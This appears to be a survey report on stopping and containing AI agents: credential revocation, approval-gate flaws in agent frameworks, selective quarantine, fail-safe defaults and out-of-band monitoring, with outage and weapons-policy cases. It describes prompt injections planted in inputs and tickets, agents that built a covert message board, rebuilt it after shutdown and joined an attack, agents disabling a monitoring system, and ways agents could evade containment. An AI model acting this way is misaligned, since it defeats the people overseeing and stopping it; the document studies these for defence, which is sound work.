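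In another test, a worker's input contained a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts, because a check at the receiving service does not depend on the agent's cooperation. When the safeguards only filtered the worker's inputs and outputs, the same instruction led to 20 successful calls after revocation.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this assumes an OAuth token that stays valid for a full hour. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. When the network works, a central lookup for every request could be faster than heartbeats. Deochake both designed the method and tested its performance, using one workstation and partly simulated network faults. The time bound follows from the protocol's rules, but its reliability across several damaged data centres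 is unproven.

### When the network breaks

Suppose a flood cuts a service off from the authority that issues and revokes permissions. The methods then behave differently:

| Method | Longest delay with a working network | Longest delay when cut off | Actions by 1,000 agents at one a second when cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central lookup for every request | Almost none | Almost none if the service fails closed; no limit if it allows unchecked requests | Almost none, or no limit |
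| One-hour token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3.6 million |
| Five-minute certificate | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 300,000 |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40,000 |

Deochake assumes that OAuth's central lookup allows requests when the authority is unreachable. That is a weakness of services designed this way, and Control Room avoids it by refusing requests then. Published lists of revoked credentials are harder to fix, because a service that cannot download the latest list has no record of new revocations.

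Expiring tokens and heartbeats still stop agents on time when the network is broken. But they also stop agents that still have permission, because those agents can no longer renew their tokens or receive heartbeats. No revocation method can avoid this entirely, because a service that receives no new information can't distinguish an agent whose permission the operator has withdrawn from one that has only lost contact. The operator can only decide beforehand how long agents may continue without contact.

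Small faults in delivery are less of a problem. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Giving agents three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. However, agents holding heartbeats for the next 30 seconds could keep working about 30 seconds longer after their controller stopped. Unlike random losses, a damaged cable can block every heartbeat for hours.

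Heartbeats also depend on accurate clocks. When the receiving service's clock ran 30 seconds slow in Deochake's tests, the delay before refusal grew from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are and may cut off honest agents. An attacker who steals the key that signs the heartbeats can keep producing them after the controller stops. The operator must then tell services to reject the old key, which again requires a network. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware to make it hard to steal.

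The heartbeats also have to come from somewhere the operator can stop them. In a test with four levels of agents, stopping the controller at the top cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds. But if an AI agent in a distant data centre produced the heartbeats itself, losing contact with the operator would not stop it or its sub-agents.

### Actions that continue during a pause

Revoking an agent's permissions works only if its actions are checked after the decision to stop. Many companies rely on the approval pauses and cancel buttons in agent frameworks, the software libraries used to build agents. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks and found that these controls can report a pause or a stop while actions continue.

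LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK each have an approval gate, which pauses an agent until a person approves or rejects a step. The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests human review only after a tool has run. Khan found the same failure in all five frameworks with a gate. An agent may split a step into branches that run at the same time. When one branch reaches the gate, it waits, but another can still issue a refund or send an email, so the person may click "reject" after that action has taken effect. In one demonstration, a web request went out 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

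To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions running alongside the gate in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. The gate therefore holds back the actions placed behind it, but it is dangerous to assume that it also pauses the agent's other work. The framework's documentation suggests this wider pause when it describes pausing the execution of the whole graph.

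Khan then ran four AI models through LangGraph on three tasks likely to produce parallel actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect during the approval pause:

| Model | Affected runs, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

In every run where a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the action went ahead. However, Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The 215 runs confirm that the failure can happen with live models but do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

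On an established benchmark of airline and retail tasks, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches containing a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. But when tasks called for two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Emergency work often involves urgent actions that can happen in parallel, so a company shouldn't rely on results from routine tasks. All four models are well behind today's best, but the flaw is in the frameworks, and a newer model could trigger it too.

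An attacker can trigger the failure on purpose. Khan hid a refund instruction in a customer-support ticket and gave the ticket to four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other actions 95 times, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The four models made such combined requests in 121 of the 400 runs, and each time the refund went through while the workflow was waiting for approval.

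The frameworks' controls for cancellation, timeouts and approval also had gaps. In several frameworks, an action running separately from the main program could finish after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout. OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this problem for timeouts by not allowing them on tools that it cannot safely interrupt. In both versions of LangGraph, an agent resuming after approval could repeat an action it had taken just before the pause, so it might pay a supplier twice.

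Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through before it can affect anything outside. It holds actions until a person decides, blocks rejected ones, recognises repeats and refuses further actions after a cancellation. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. On the airline and retail benchmark, it added about one millisecond to each action that changed a record and refused no legitimate actions.

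SoundGate's protection depends on every tool using it. If a programmer adds a new payment tool and forgets to connect it to SoundGate, that tool can still act during a pause. Khan also describes ways to make the operating system block network traffic that bypasses the gate, which would catch many such mistakes. SoundGate does not ensure that anyone decides on the actions it holds, so in a disaster, urgent actions could wait for hours because the only person able to approve them is busy or out of reach.

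### Cutting off only the affected work

An operator who finds a fault in one agent could stop only that agent, but others may already have read its output and begun acting on it. Stopping every agent would stop those too, but it would also halt work that the fault hadn't affected. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that records what each agent has read and, after an alert, traces where the faulty output went.

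Every message and device command from an agent in this system passes through a program at the agent's site, which can pause a task or withdraw a particular permission. The agents do not hold device passwords. A central coordinator combines the sites' records and offers two responses. Full quarantine pauses all affected agents and blocks what they are about to send. The other, an optimised cut, considers only permissions that can be withdrawn in time and looks for the least disruptive set to withdraw that will still prevent every harmful action.

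Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a smart-home service. A planning agent provides a schedule for the devices, and an assistant reads it while answering people's questions. The assistant operates a desk lamp in response to about 30% of the questions. A separate automation agent controls two other devices without using the schedule.

The researchers put an error in the schedule, which then affected the assistant's later answers through its memory. In one set of runs, an alert flagged the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The figures below count what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs:

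| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Affected answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule had no effect because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy automation agent. Airlock avoided both problems, although stopping the assistant's team gave exactly the same results as full quarantine. The optimised cut kept the assistant available, but the error still affected nearly all its answers. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers as not needing protection. That may be acceptable for a desk lamp, but a hospital would need to protect answers that nurses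 use to decide on a dose.

When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, rejecting the schedule, worked best. It prevented every faulty command and left all 45 answers correct, while both versions of Airlock left only nine correct. Airlock's record of what each agent has read could still help by showing the operator whether rejecting the source would be enough.

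The case for selective containment is stronger in other tests, where there was more unrelated work to save. Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also blocked every faulty action. In the smart home, the first preventable lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the later alert. Control messages to the busiest site could take about 2.3 seconds, so there was usually time to intervene. A damaged network could delay those messages until it was too late, or prevent the coordinator from receiving records and sending orders at all.

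Airlock would also help little if the fault were in a model that every agent ran, because tracing one agent's output would not reveal that the others were making the same mistake.

Zhan and colleagues assume that agents do not adapt to evade Airlock, and that every message and action passes through the system. These assumptions are reasonable for a corrupted schedule or an agent following a planted instruction, but much less safe for agents that deliberately avoid control. Such agents might communicate through a shared file that Airlock does not monitor, leaving no record of which agents had read what.

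Zhan and colleagues motivate their work with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which agents used passwords they legitimately held to turn a shared software repository into a message board. Within two days of staff shutting that board down, newly started agents had built another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and some 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials could not restrain new agents that received fresh ones. Operators who suspect agents of working around controls this way have good reason to stop every agent that could have joined in and to hold back new ones, even though this will also stop some harmless work.

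## Fail-safe defaults when contact or authority is lost

An AI agent that loses its permissions can usually stop making requests without harming anyone, but a drone in the air or a ventilator attached to a patient has to keep doing something. Designers therefore choose a fail-safe default in advance, which the machine follows if the network fails or if heartbeats, the periodic proofs of permission, stop arriving. A default that suits one machine may be a bad choice when a thousand machines follow it at once.

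### The options

| Default | What the system does | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Takes no new actions | A situation in which inaction is safe |
| Hold | Keeps its last settings or course | Conditions that change slowly |
| Return to base | Goes back to a known safe place | Power, navigation and room at the base |
| Continue at reduced capacity | Does only essential or low-risk work | A list of that work, made beforehand |
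| Hand over | Passes control to a person or another system | Someone free to take over |

Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can continue an essential function at reduced capacity after a fault. For software that must check permission before serving a request, the main choice is between failing closed (refusing all requests when the check is unavailable) and failing open (allowing them).

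Stopping is better than continuing when pH > (1 − p)C, the same inequality used to decide whether to cut off a suspicious agent. Here p is the chance that continuing would be wrong, because someone has withdrawn permission or the last instructions are out of date. H is the harm that would follow, and C is the harm done by stopping needlessly. All three can grow as the outage goes on, so the best default for ten minutes may not be the best for a week.

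Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers and staff loses contact with the service that authorises payments. If there is a 2% chance that somebody has withdrawn its permission, in which case it could send $500,000 to the wrong accounts, continuing has an expected cost of $10,000. Stopping for an hour might cost $1,000 in late fees if the agent still has permission, an expected cost of $980, so the agent should stop. If the outage lasts four days and includes a payday, stopping might cost $50,000, and continuing would be better.

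Reduced capacity would be better than either over those four days. The agent could pay only accounts that staff had approved beforehand, up to $20,000 a day. It could then misdirect at most $80,000, for an expected cost of $1,600. If leaving the other bills unpaid costs $5,000, the total is about $6,500. Whichever default the company picks, the agent needs a rule for payments it has already begun, or it may make them twice after a restart.

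A ventilator that loses contact with the hospital network should keep running, because the patient may be unable to breathe alone and could die within minutes if it stopped. It should hold its last settings, which will probably remain suitable for a while, sound an alarm and hand over to a nurse. It can still use an internal sensor to limit dangerous air pressure, since that does not require the network.

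If a delivery drone switched off its motors when it lost contact, it would fall, and it can hover only until its battery runs down. Holding its course could take it into airspace that rescue helicopters are using. Returning to base is usually better, but the drone may be unable to find its way if the outage also affects satellite navigation. It therefore needs a second default, such as descending slowly onto the nearest site that its operator has already checked.

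### When every system follows its default

Suppose that 300 drones lose contact and fly back to a depot with ten landing pads. If each landing takes two minutes, the pads can handle five drones a minute, and the last drone will land after an hour. If the drones arrive with 20 minutes of battery left, 100 can land and the other 200 have to come down somewhere else. Returning to base is a safe default for each drone only if few enough others are returning at the same time.

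To choose a default for a whole fleet, designers should replace C with the harm from all the systems stopping together, which may be far more than the harm from one stopping multiplied by the number of systems. If one company's payment agent stops, its suppliers can borrow or wait, but this is harder if every agent in a region stops, because the suppliers' other customers aren't paying them either. Some defaults also fail when every system uses them at once. For example, forty ventilators can all hold their settings at the same time, but they can't all hand over to the same five nurses.

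Continuing can also do more harm when systems share software and the same outdated instructions, because they may all be wrong to continue. If they acted independently, only some would be. So giving the whole fleet a more permissive default won't necessarily help, even when stopping is harmful. The drone operator could instead assign different landing sites to different drones before takeoff, which would need no communication during the outage.

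### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car can also request confirmation from remote staff that its choice is safe.

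It is a sensible precaution for a single car to request help, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision at a junction could kill someone. But in the blackout a great many cars requested help within a short time. Fortune reported that some stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, so that drivers had to swerve around them.

A small excess of requests can produce long waits. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and cars send 90. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes for an answer. Meanwhile the waiting cars block other traffic, including cars driven by people. A larger staff could answer more requests, but a large enough blackout could still produce more than they could handle.

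Waymo blamed the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals for most of the gridlock. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, the company said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion.

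SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. Compared with Waymo's count of successful crossings, it would mean about one stall for every five successes, although the two counts may not be comparable. A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the episode on 2 March 2026.

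A little after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended service. A spokesperson quoted by Mission Local (2025) said one reason was to keep access clear for emergency crews. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. Parking is a much better default than stopping in a traffic lane, and returning in waves avoids crowding the depots. But Waymo had to send these orders during an outage that also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Axios warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of stalled robotaxis blocking the way.

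Waymo promised a fleet-wide software update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. A car that has evidence that a whole district is dark should need to ask about individual junctions less often. This moves the default from handing over towards continuing with caution, which is probably right for a blackout, since the queue of cars was itself a danger. But if the new software misjudges some kind of junction, every car may make the same mistake there without a person checking.

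The update does not remove the need for a default that works without a connection. For instance, a car could pull over by itself if it has received no answer for two minutes and detects a safe place to park.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

The dispute over failing open or closed involves the same kind of trade-off, but the choice made for a single service can affect thousands of companies. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, uses a program called Service Control to check whether each request has permission and whether the customer is within its usage quota.

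According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May 2025. They released it one region at a time, which would normally have limited the damage from a bug. But the faulty code ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Copies reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting worldwide.

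A bug in a quota check caused requests that needed the check to fail, even legitimate ones. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, describes this as failing closed and lists Spotify, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. The bug also stopped people from buying tickets. Ventrata, a booking-software company, reported that its own systems still worked but that some web orders and payments might not be going through.

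The new check came with an emergency off switch, which Google calls a red button. The bad data spread within seconds. Staff identified the cause within ten minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished applying it within 40.

Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they shared. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, which adds random delays and lengthens the wait after each failed attempt. Staff had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, so the restart there lasted longer than the original fault.

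Congdon concludes that off switches are necessary but can't replace introducing changes gradually. Congdon thinks the most important improvement Google promised was to spread global data in stages, with time to notice errors. This would have helped whichever way Service Control failed, because most regions would never have received the blank fields.

Google also promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. This is easy to justify for quotas, because refusing every request for an hour does much more harm than letting them through without a quota check. Some customers may use more computing than they should, but Google can bill or restrict them later.

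Permission checks are different, because if they failed open, an attacker who could crash them might be able to read other companies' files. With checks that fail closed, the same attacker can only put the service out of action, which is easier to repair than a leak of medical records. Google's report does not say whether permission checks will fail open too. Dividing the service into parts would at least let engineers choose a different default for each check.

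### Why OpenAI made the opposite choice

Control Room, OpenAI's service for halting research jobs, fails closed. One reason this makes sense is that stopping the jobs does little harm. If Control Room fails, training runs and experiments wait, and the company loses time and money. Google's outage, by contrast, stopped customers all over the world from doing things unrelated to Google.

Continuing without Control Room could also be much more harmful than exceeding a quota, because staff would lose their main way of stopping models that may be dangerous. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the rule applies whether Control Room fails by accident or because of an attacker.

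That attacker might be a research agent. If Control Room failed open, an agent could escape it by breaking it. Because it fails closed, an agent that breaks it loses the model output it needs to continue. This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's agents had already disabled an internal monitoring system.

OpenAI gives similar advice to outside developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It recommends checking each proposed action and blocking it when no review is available.

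Failing closed makes the checking service's reliability more important. If Control Room were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, researchers would lose nearly nine hours of work. Longer or more frequent outages would increase the temptation to build a bypass, which a misbehaving agent could later use to evade the checks. Raj reports that OpenAI designed the service to keep running when other systems fail. It will also need a controlled restart, or permission requests from every waiting job may arrive at once and overwhelm it, as the copies of Service Control overwhelmed their database.

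The same default would be harder to defend for OpenAI's public services. If ambulance dispatchers relied on a model, refusing all requests could lead to deaths. A better default might allow a short list of emergency uses to continue, with tight limits on what the model can do, and refuse everything else.

### Weapons that lose their link

In a war, the enemy may cut contact by jamming the radio link, which means drowning it out with noise. The main U.S. policy on what a weapon may then do is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

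Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon should attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may still steer itself and time its own shot.

A sentence in the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be incapable, after losing contact, of selecting and attacking targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 directive that replaced it does not include that sentence, though people still sometimes describe the rule as current.

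The 2023 version is more general. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A jammed weapon can't get that input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits, but losing the link does not by itself require it to stop sooner.

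The directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it explains that this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It specifically states that designers do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk by making a weapon that never attacks.

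Some of the 2012 rule survives through the definitions. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. The policy does not forbid such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those protecting a crewed ship from incoming missiles, are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

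Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite a "human in the loop" requirement that is not in the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews and limited waivers, and calls for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

The military objection to making weapons stop when the link fails is that an enemy can then disarm them by jamming the link. A jammer may also affect many weapons at once, so a cautious default could leave soldiers undefended across a whole section of the front. On this view, a weapon that needs permission throughout a battle will be useless against any competent enemy.

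The objection is much weaker against the 2012 rule than it first appears, because that rule allowed a weapon to finish attacking a target that a person had already selected. A missile on its way to a chosen bridge could continue without a link. Jamming prevented only the selection of new targets, which is a serious limitation against moving vehicles but falls far short of disarming the weapon completely.

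If weapons are allowed to choose their own targets after losing contact, an enemy could jam them to trigger that change, then set out decoys or send false signals that make friendly vehicles look hostile. If 200 drones each had an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, they would make two such mistakes on average. But if they shared a weakness that the decoys exploited, most of them might make the same mistake, and the jamming would prevent operators from recalling them.

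The case for continuing to operate after losing contact is stronger for close defence. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the crew could die if it waits for the link to return. As with the ventilator, inaction is the dangerous choice. Letting the gun continue is easier to accept if it attacks only objects moving like missiles within a small area and someone on board can switch it off by hand. The case is weaker for a drone that searches a town for soldiers.

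American policy may be moving towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, suggests the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". This argument is more about speed than jamming, but both are reasons to want weapons that can act without waiting for a person. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

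Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The deadline fell in early September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them entirely, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

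Limits set before launch can partly answer the jamming objection. A commander might authorise a drone to attack tanks in one empty valley for 30 minutes, with or without a link. Jamming would not disarm the drone during that time, but an enemy could wait it out. Authorising six hours would make waiting less effective. But if the link were jammed, the commander could not stop the drone from attacking tanks after friendly forces entered the valley or the two sides agreed a ceasefire.

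## Monitoring and command channels that survive the failure

People need a working channel to send an order like Waymo's, which told stalled cars to pull over during a blackout. They also need one to find out that such an order is necessary. An out-of-band channel, which does not depend on the system it monitors, should serve both purposes, but many channels that look separate depend on that system indirectly.

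A monitoring or command channel should not share a network, power supply, login service, software or suppliers with the system whose failure it must survive. Staff must also be able to reach the channel's equipment without using anything the failure may have broken, such as an electronic door lock. The power cut in San Francisco disabled a shared power supply. In four other outages, organisations had overlooked the remaining dependencies.

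### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators had been working without alarms for nearly two hours. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, after which the alarm program stalled while processing an event and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the program failed, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

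The operators did not realise that anything was wrong with their computers. The alarm system was silent whenever the grid was healthy, so they had no reason to find its silence suspicious. Pens on many of the paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading, as they would have if the grid were steady. A few charts had their own direct signals and worked all afternoon, but they mostly showed frequency, which revealed little about the state of the power lines.

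At 14:32, a neighbouring utility, AEP, called FirstEnergy about a brief fault it had measured at its own end of a line connecting the two companies. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant because nothing on FirstEnergy's own system supported it. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down.

FirstEnergy's computer staff had received automatic pages about the servers. They restarted the main one at 15:08, saw that all its programs were running and thought they had fixed it, but the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody told them about the missing alarms until 15:42. They then discussed a full restart with the operators but decided against it because it would have left the control room with even less information while the grid was in danger. The cascade began at about 16:06.

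A separate organisation, the regional coordinator MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its main tool for modelling the grid was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the tool's automatic trigger to fix a problem, forgotten to switch it back on, and gone to lunch. MISO's software and fault were different from FirstEnergy's, but this independence did not prevent both organisations from losing their view of the grid on the same afternoon.

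*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, found that the failed computers and alarms contributed directly to the operators' lack of awareness. NERC's later standard, *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests a heartbeat or "watchdog". The monitor may run inside the same system, as long as a stalled alarm processor does not stop it too.

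If FirstEnergy had used a heartbeat that sent a test event through the whole alarm program to the operators' screens every minute, a missing event could have exposed the stall by about 14:16. A heartbeat that only checked whether the program was running would have missed the stall, because the frozen program passed that check at 15:08.

### Locked out at Facebook and Rogers

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who could still control their equipment, Facebook's engineers lost both their view of the network and their control over it in an outage that began at about 15:40 UTC on 4 October 2021. Facebook (2021) explained that a maintenance command meant to assess capacity on the network linking its data centres had disconnected all of them. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug.

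Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which translate web names into numerical addresses. A site that cannot reach the data centres stops advertising its address to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, but this time every site lost contact and stopped advertising its address. Many of the tools that engineers used to investigate outages also broke because they needed DNS.

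The out-of-band network was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where the company had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* reports that the card-key system had stopped working. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login. The outage lasted about seven hours.

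Outsiders could see part of what had happened. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the effect to someone pulling the cables from Facebook's data centres. ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis* reports errors worldwide before DNS failed and for some time after it returned, which pointed to a fault deeper than DNS. Facebook promised stronger testing and more drills. Its existing drills, which simulated the loss of a region, had helped staff bring services back gradually, but none had simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres.

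Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review submitted to the national regulator, the CRTC, traces it to a filter that staff deleted at 4:43 a.m. Eastern time during a network upgrade. The filter had limited the routing information reaching the core of the network. Without it, too many routes reached the core routers, which became overwhelmed and began failing within two minutes. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but its software reduced the rating for this step to low because earlier steps had gone well.

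More than 12 million customers lost service. Many could not call 911 because the radio masts were still on, so their phones did not switch to another company's network.

During the Rogers outage, engineers could not use their usual network for managing the routers because it depended on the core network that had failed. The operations centre had no backup link from another company, and most staff relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. Staff needed just over two hours to reach the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers sent SIM cards from other mobile operators to its sites so employees could talk to one another. Engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, which made it harder to tell which one to reverse. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and Rogers did not fully restore service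 until the next morning.

Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, bought links from other companies for its operations centre and other important sites, and given incident staff backup phone connections. It also added overload protection to the core routers. A larger project to give mobile and fixed-line services separate cores was unfinished when Xona Partners completed its review. The CRTC told Rogers in its *Assessment of Rogers’ measures to improve reliability* to report on its progress by 4 July 2025.

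### OpenAI knew the cause and could not act

On 11 December 2024, engineers at OpenAI identified a fault in a new monitoring service within minutes but could not use the controls they needed to remove it. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service was meant to collect detailed measurements from the company's clusters, groups of computers that work together. Engineers had tried it on a test cluster the day before without trouble, and they applied it to all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time.

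The service made every computer send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane, the software that manages the cluster. The cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. If the cost is proportional to the number of computers, n, and all n of them send requests, then

total load ∝ n × n = n²

A cluster ten times larger would therefore put a hundred times the load on its control plane, which helps explain why the test found no problem. Services could also use stored DNS records to find one another for a while, so the rollout continued before the damage was obvious.

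Alerts sounded at 3:13, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. They needed the control planes to remove the new service, but the service had overloaded them. They shrank clusters, blocked new administrative requests and added capacity until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after the engineers found the cause.

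OpenAI promised more gradual rollouts that would check the health of control planes as well as services. It also planned to let services run longer without a control plane and to create "break-glass" access, which is emergency access that works even when the control plane is overloaded. Such access needs capacity that ordinary requests cannot use up.

### Checking a control room for shared dependencies

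To find such problems in advance, staff can list everything the watched system needs, then everything each of those things needs, and continue until nothing new appears. They then make a second list in the same way for the monitoring or command channel. If D(system) and D(channel) are the complete lists, the danger lies in

D(system) ∩ D(channel)

which means the items that appear on both. Any one of these could disable the system and the channel together.

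Suppose a water company uses AI agents in a rented data centre to run 40 pumping stations. Its control room has a backup screen that shows the water level in each tank, and a command that returns a station to its simple local controller. The agents use the company's fibre network, while the backup screen and the command use a mobile link, so the staff believe they are independent. A check might turn up the following:

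| Item | What the staff find | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The nearest mobile mast sends its traffic through the company's fibre duct | Install radios that reach the stations directly |
| Power | The control room has a generator, but the mast's battery lasts only four hours | Give the radios their own batteries and solar panels |
| Login service | The backup screen requires the company's online sign-in | Create a local emergency account |
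| Software | One alarm program supplies the warnings on both screens | Connect float switches in the tanks to warning lamps by radio |
| Suppliers | One contractor updates both screens on the same night | Update them a week apart and hire another firm to maintain the radios |
| Staff access | The equipment room's electronic lock also needs the online sign-in | Keep a metal key on site |

Radios for all 40 stations may cost too much. If six stations hold most of the city's stored water, the company could start with those and accept that it might temporarily be unable to monitor the rest.

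The staff should also ask what they would see if the channel itself failed. If a lamp lights only when a tank is low, it stays dark both when the tank is full and when the radio is broken. The company could instead keep the lamp lit while the tank is full and the link is working. A dark lamp would then mean low water or a fault, and someone would need to check for both.

Emergency access can make a system less secure. An intruder or a misbehaving AI agent could also use the local account, so the company might keep the password on paper in a sealed envelope and alert several people whenever anyone uses the account. Facebook decided that its tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a social network, but a water company needs to recover faster.

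### Different equipment in nuclear control rooms

The float switches and lamps also protect against a flaw in the company's software, because they work on a different principle. This kind of difference is known as diversity, and a federal design rule has long required US nuclear plants to use it in their protection systems "to the extent practical". *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for its reviewers, warns that engineers cannot fully test most digital safety systems, so a hidden design flaw may disable every copy at once or make them all act needlessly. The copies may also share networks, power supplies and display stations.

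*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the text of the current policy on displays and controls, which dates from 2023. A plant with a digital safety system must have displays and manual controls in its main control room that are independent of that system and unlikely to fail from the same cause. Operators must be able to use them to start the plant's critical safety functions and to monitor the measurements that support those functions. A second digital system can qualify if it is different enough from the first, since the displays and controls do not have to be hardwired. An applicant may also propose another approach if the plant would be comparably safe.

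The policy accepts manual action as a backup for a failed safety system only if operators can act quickly enough. A panel of switches may therefore be enough when they have half an hour, but a second automatic system is needed when they have only seconds.

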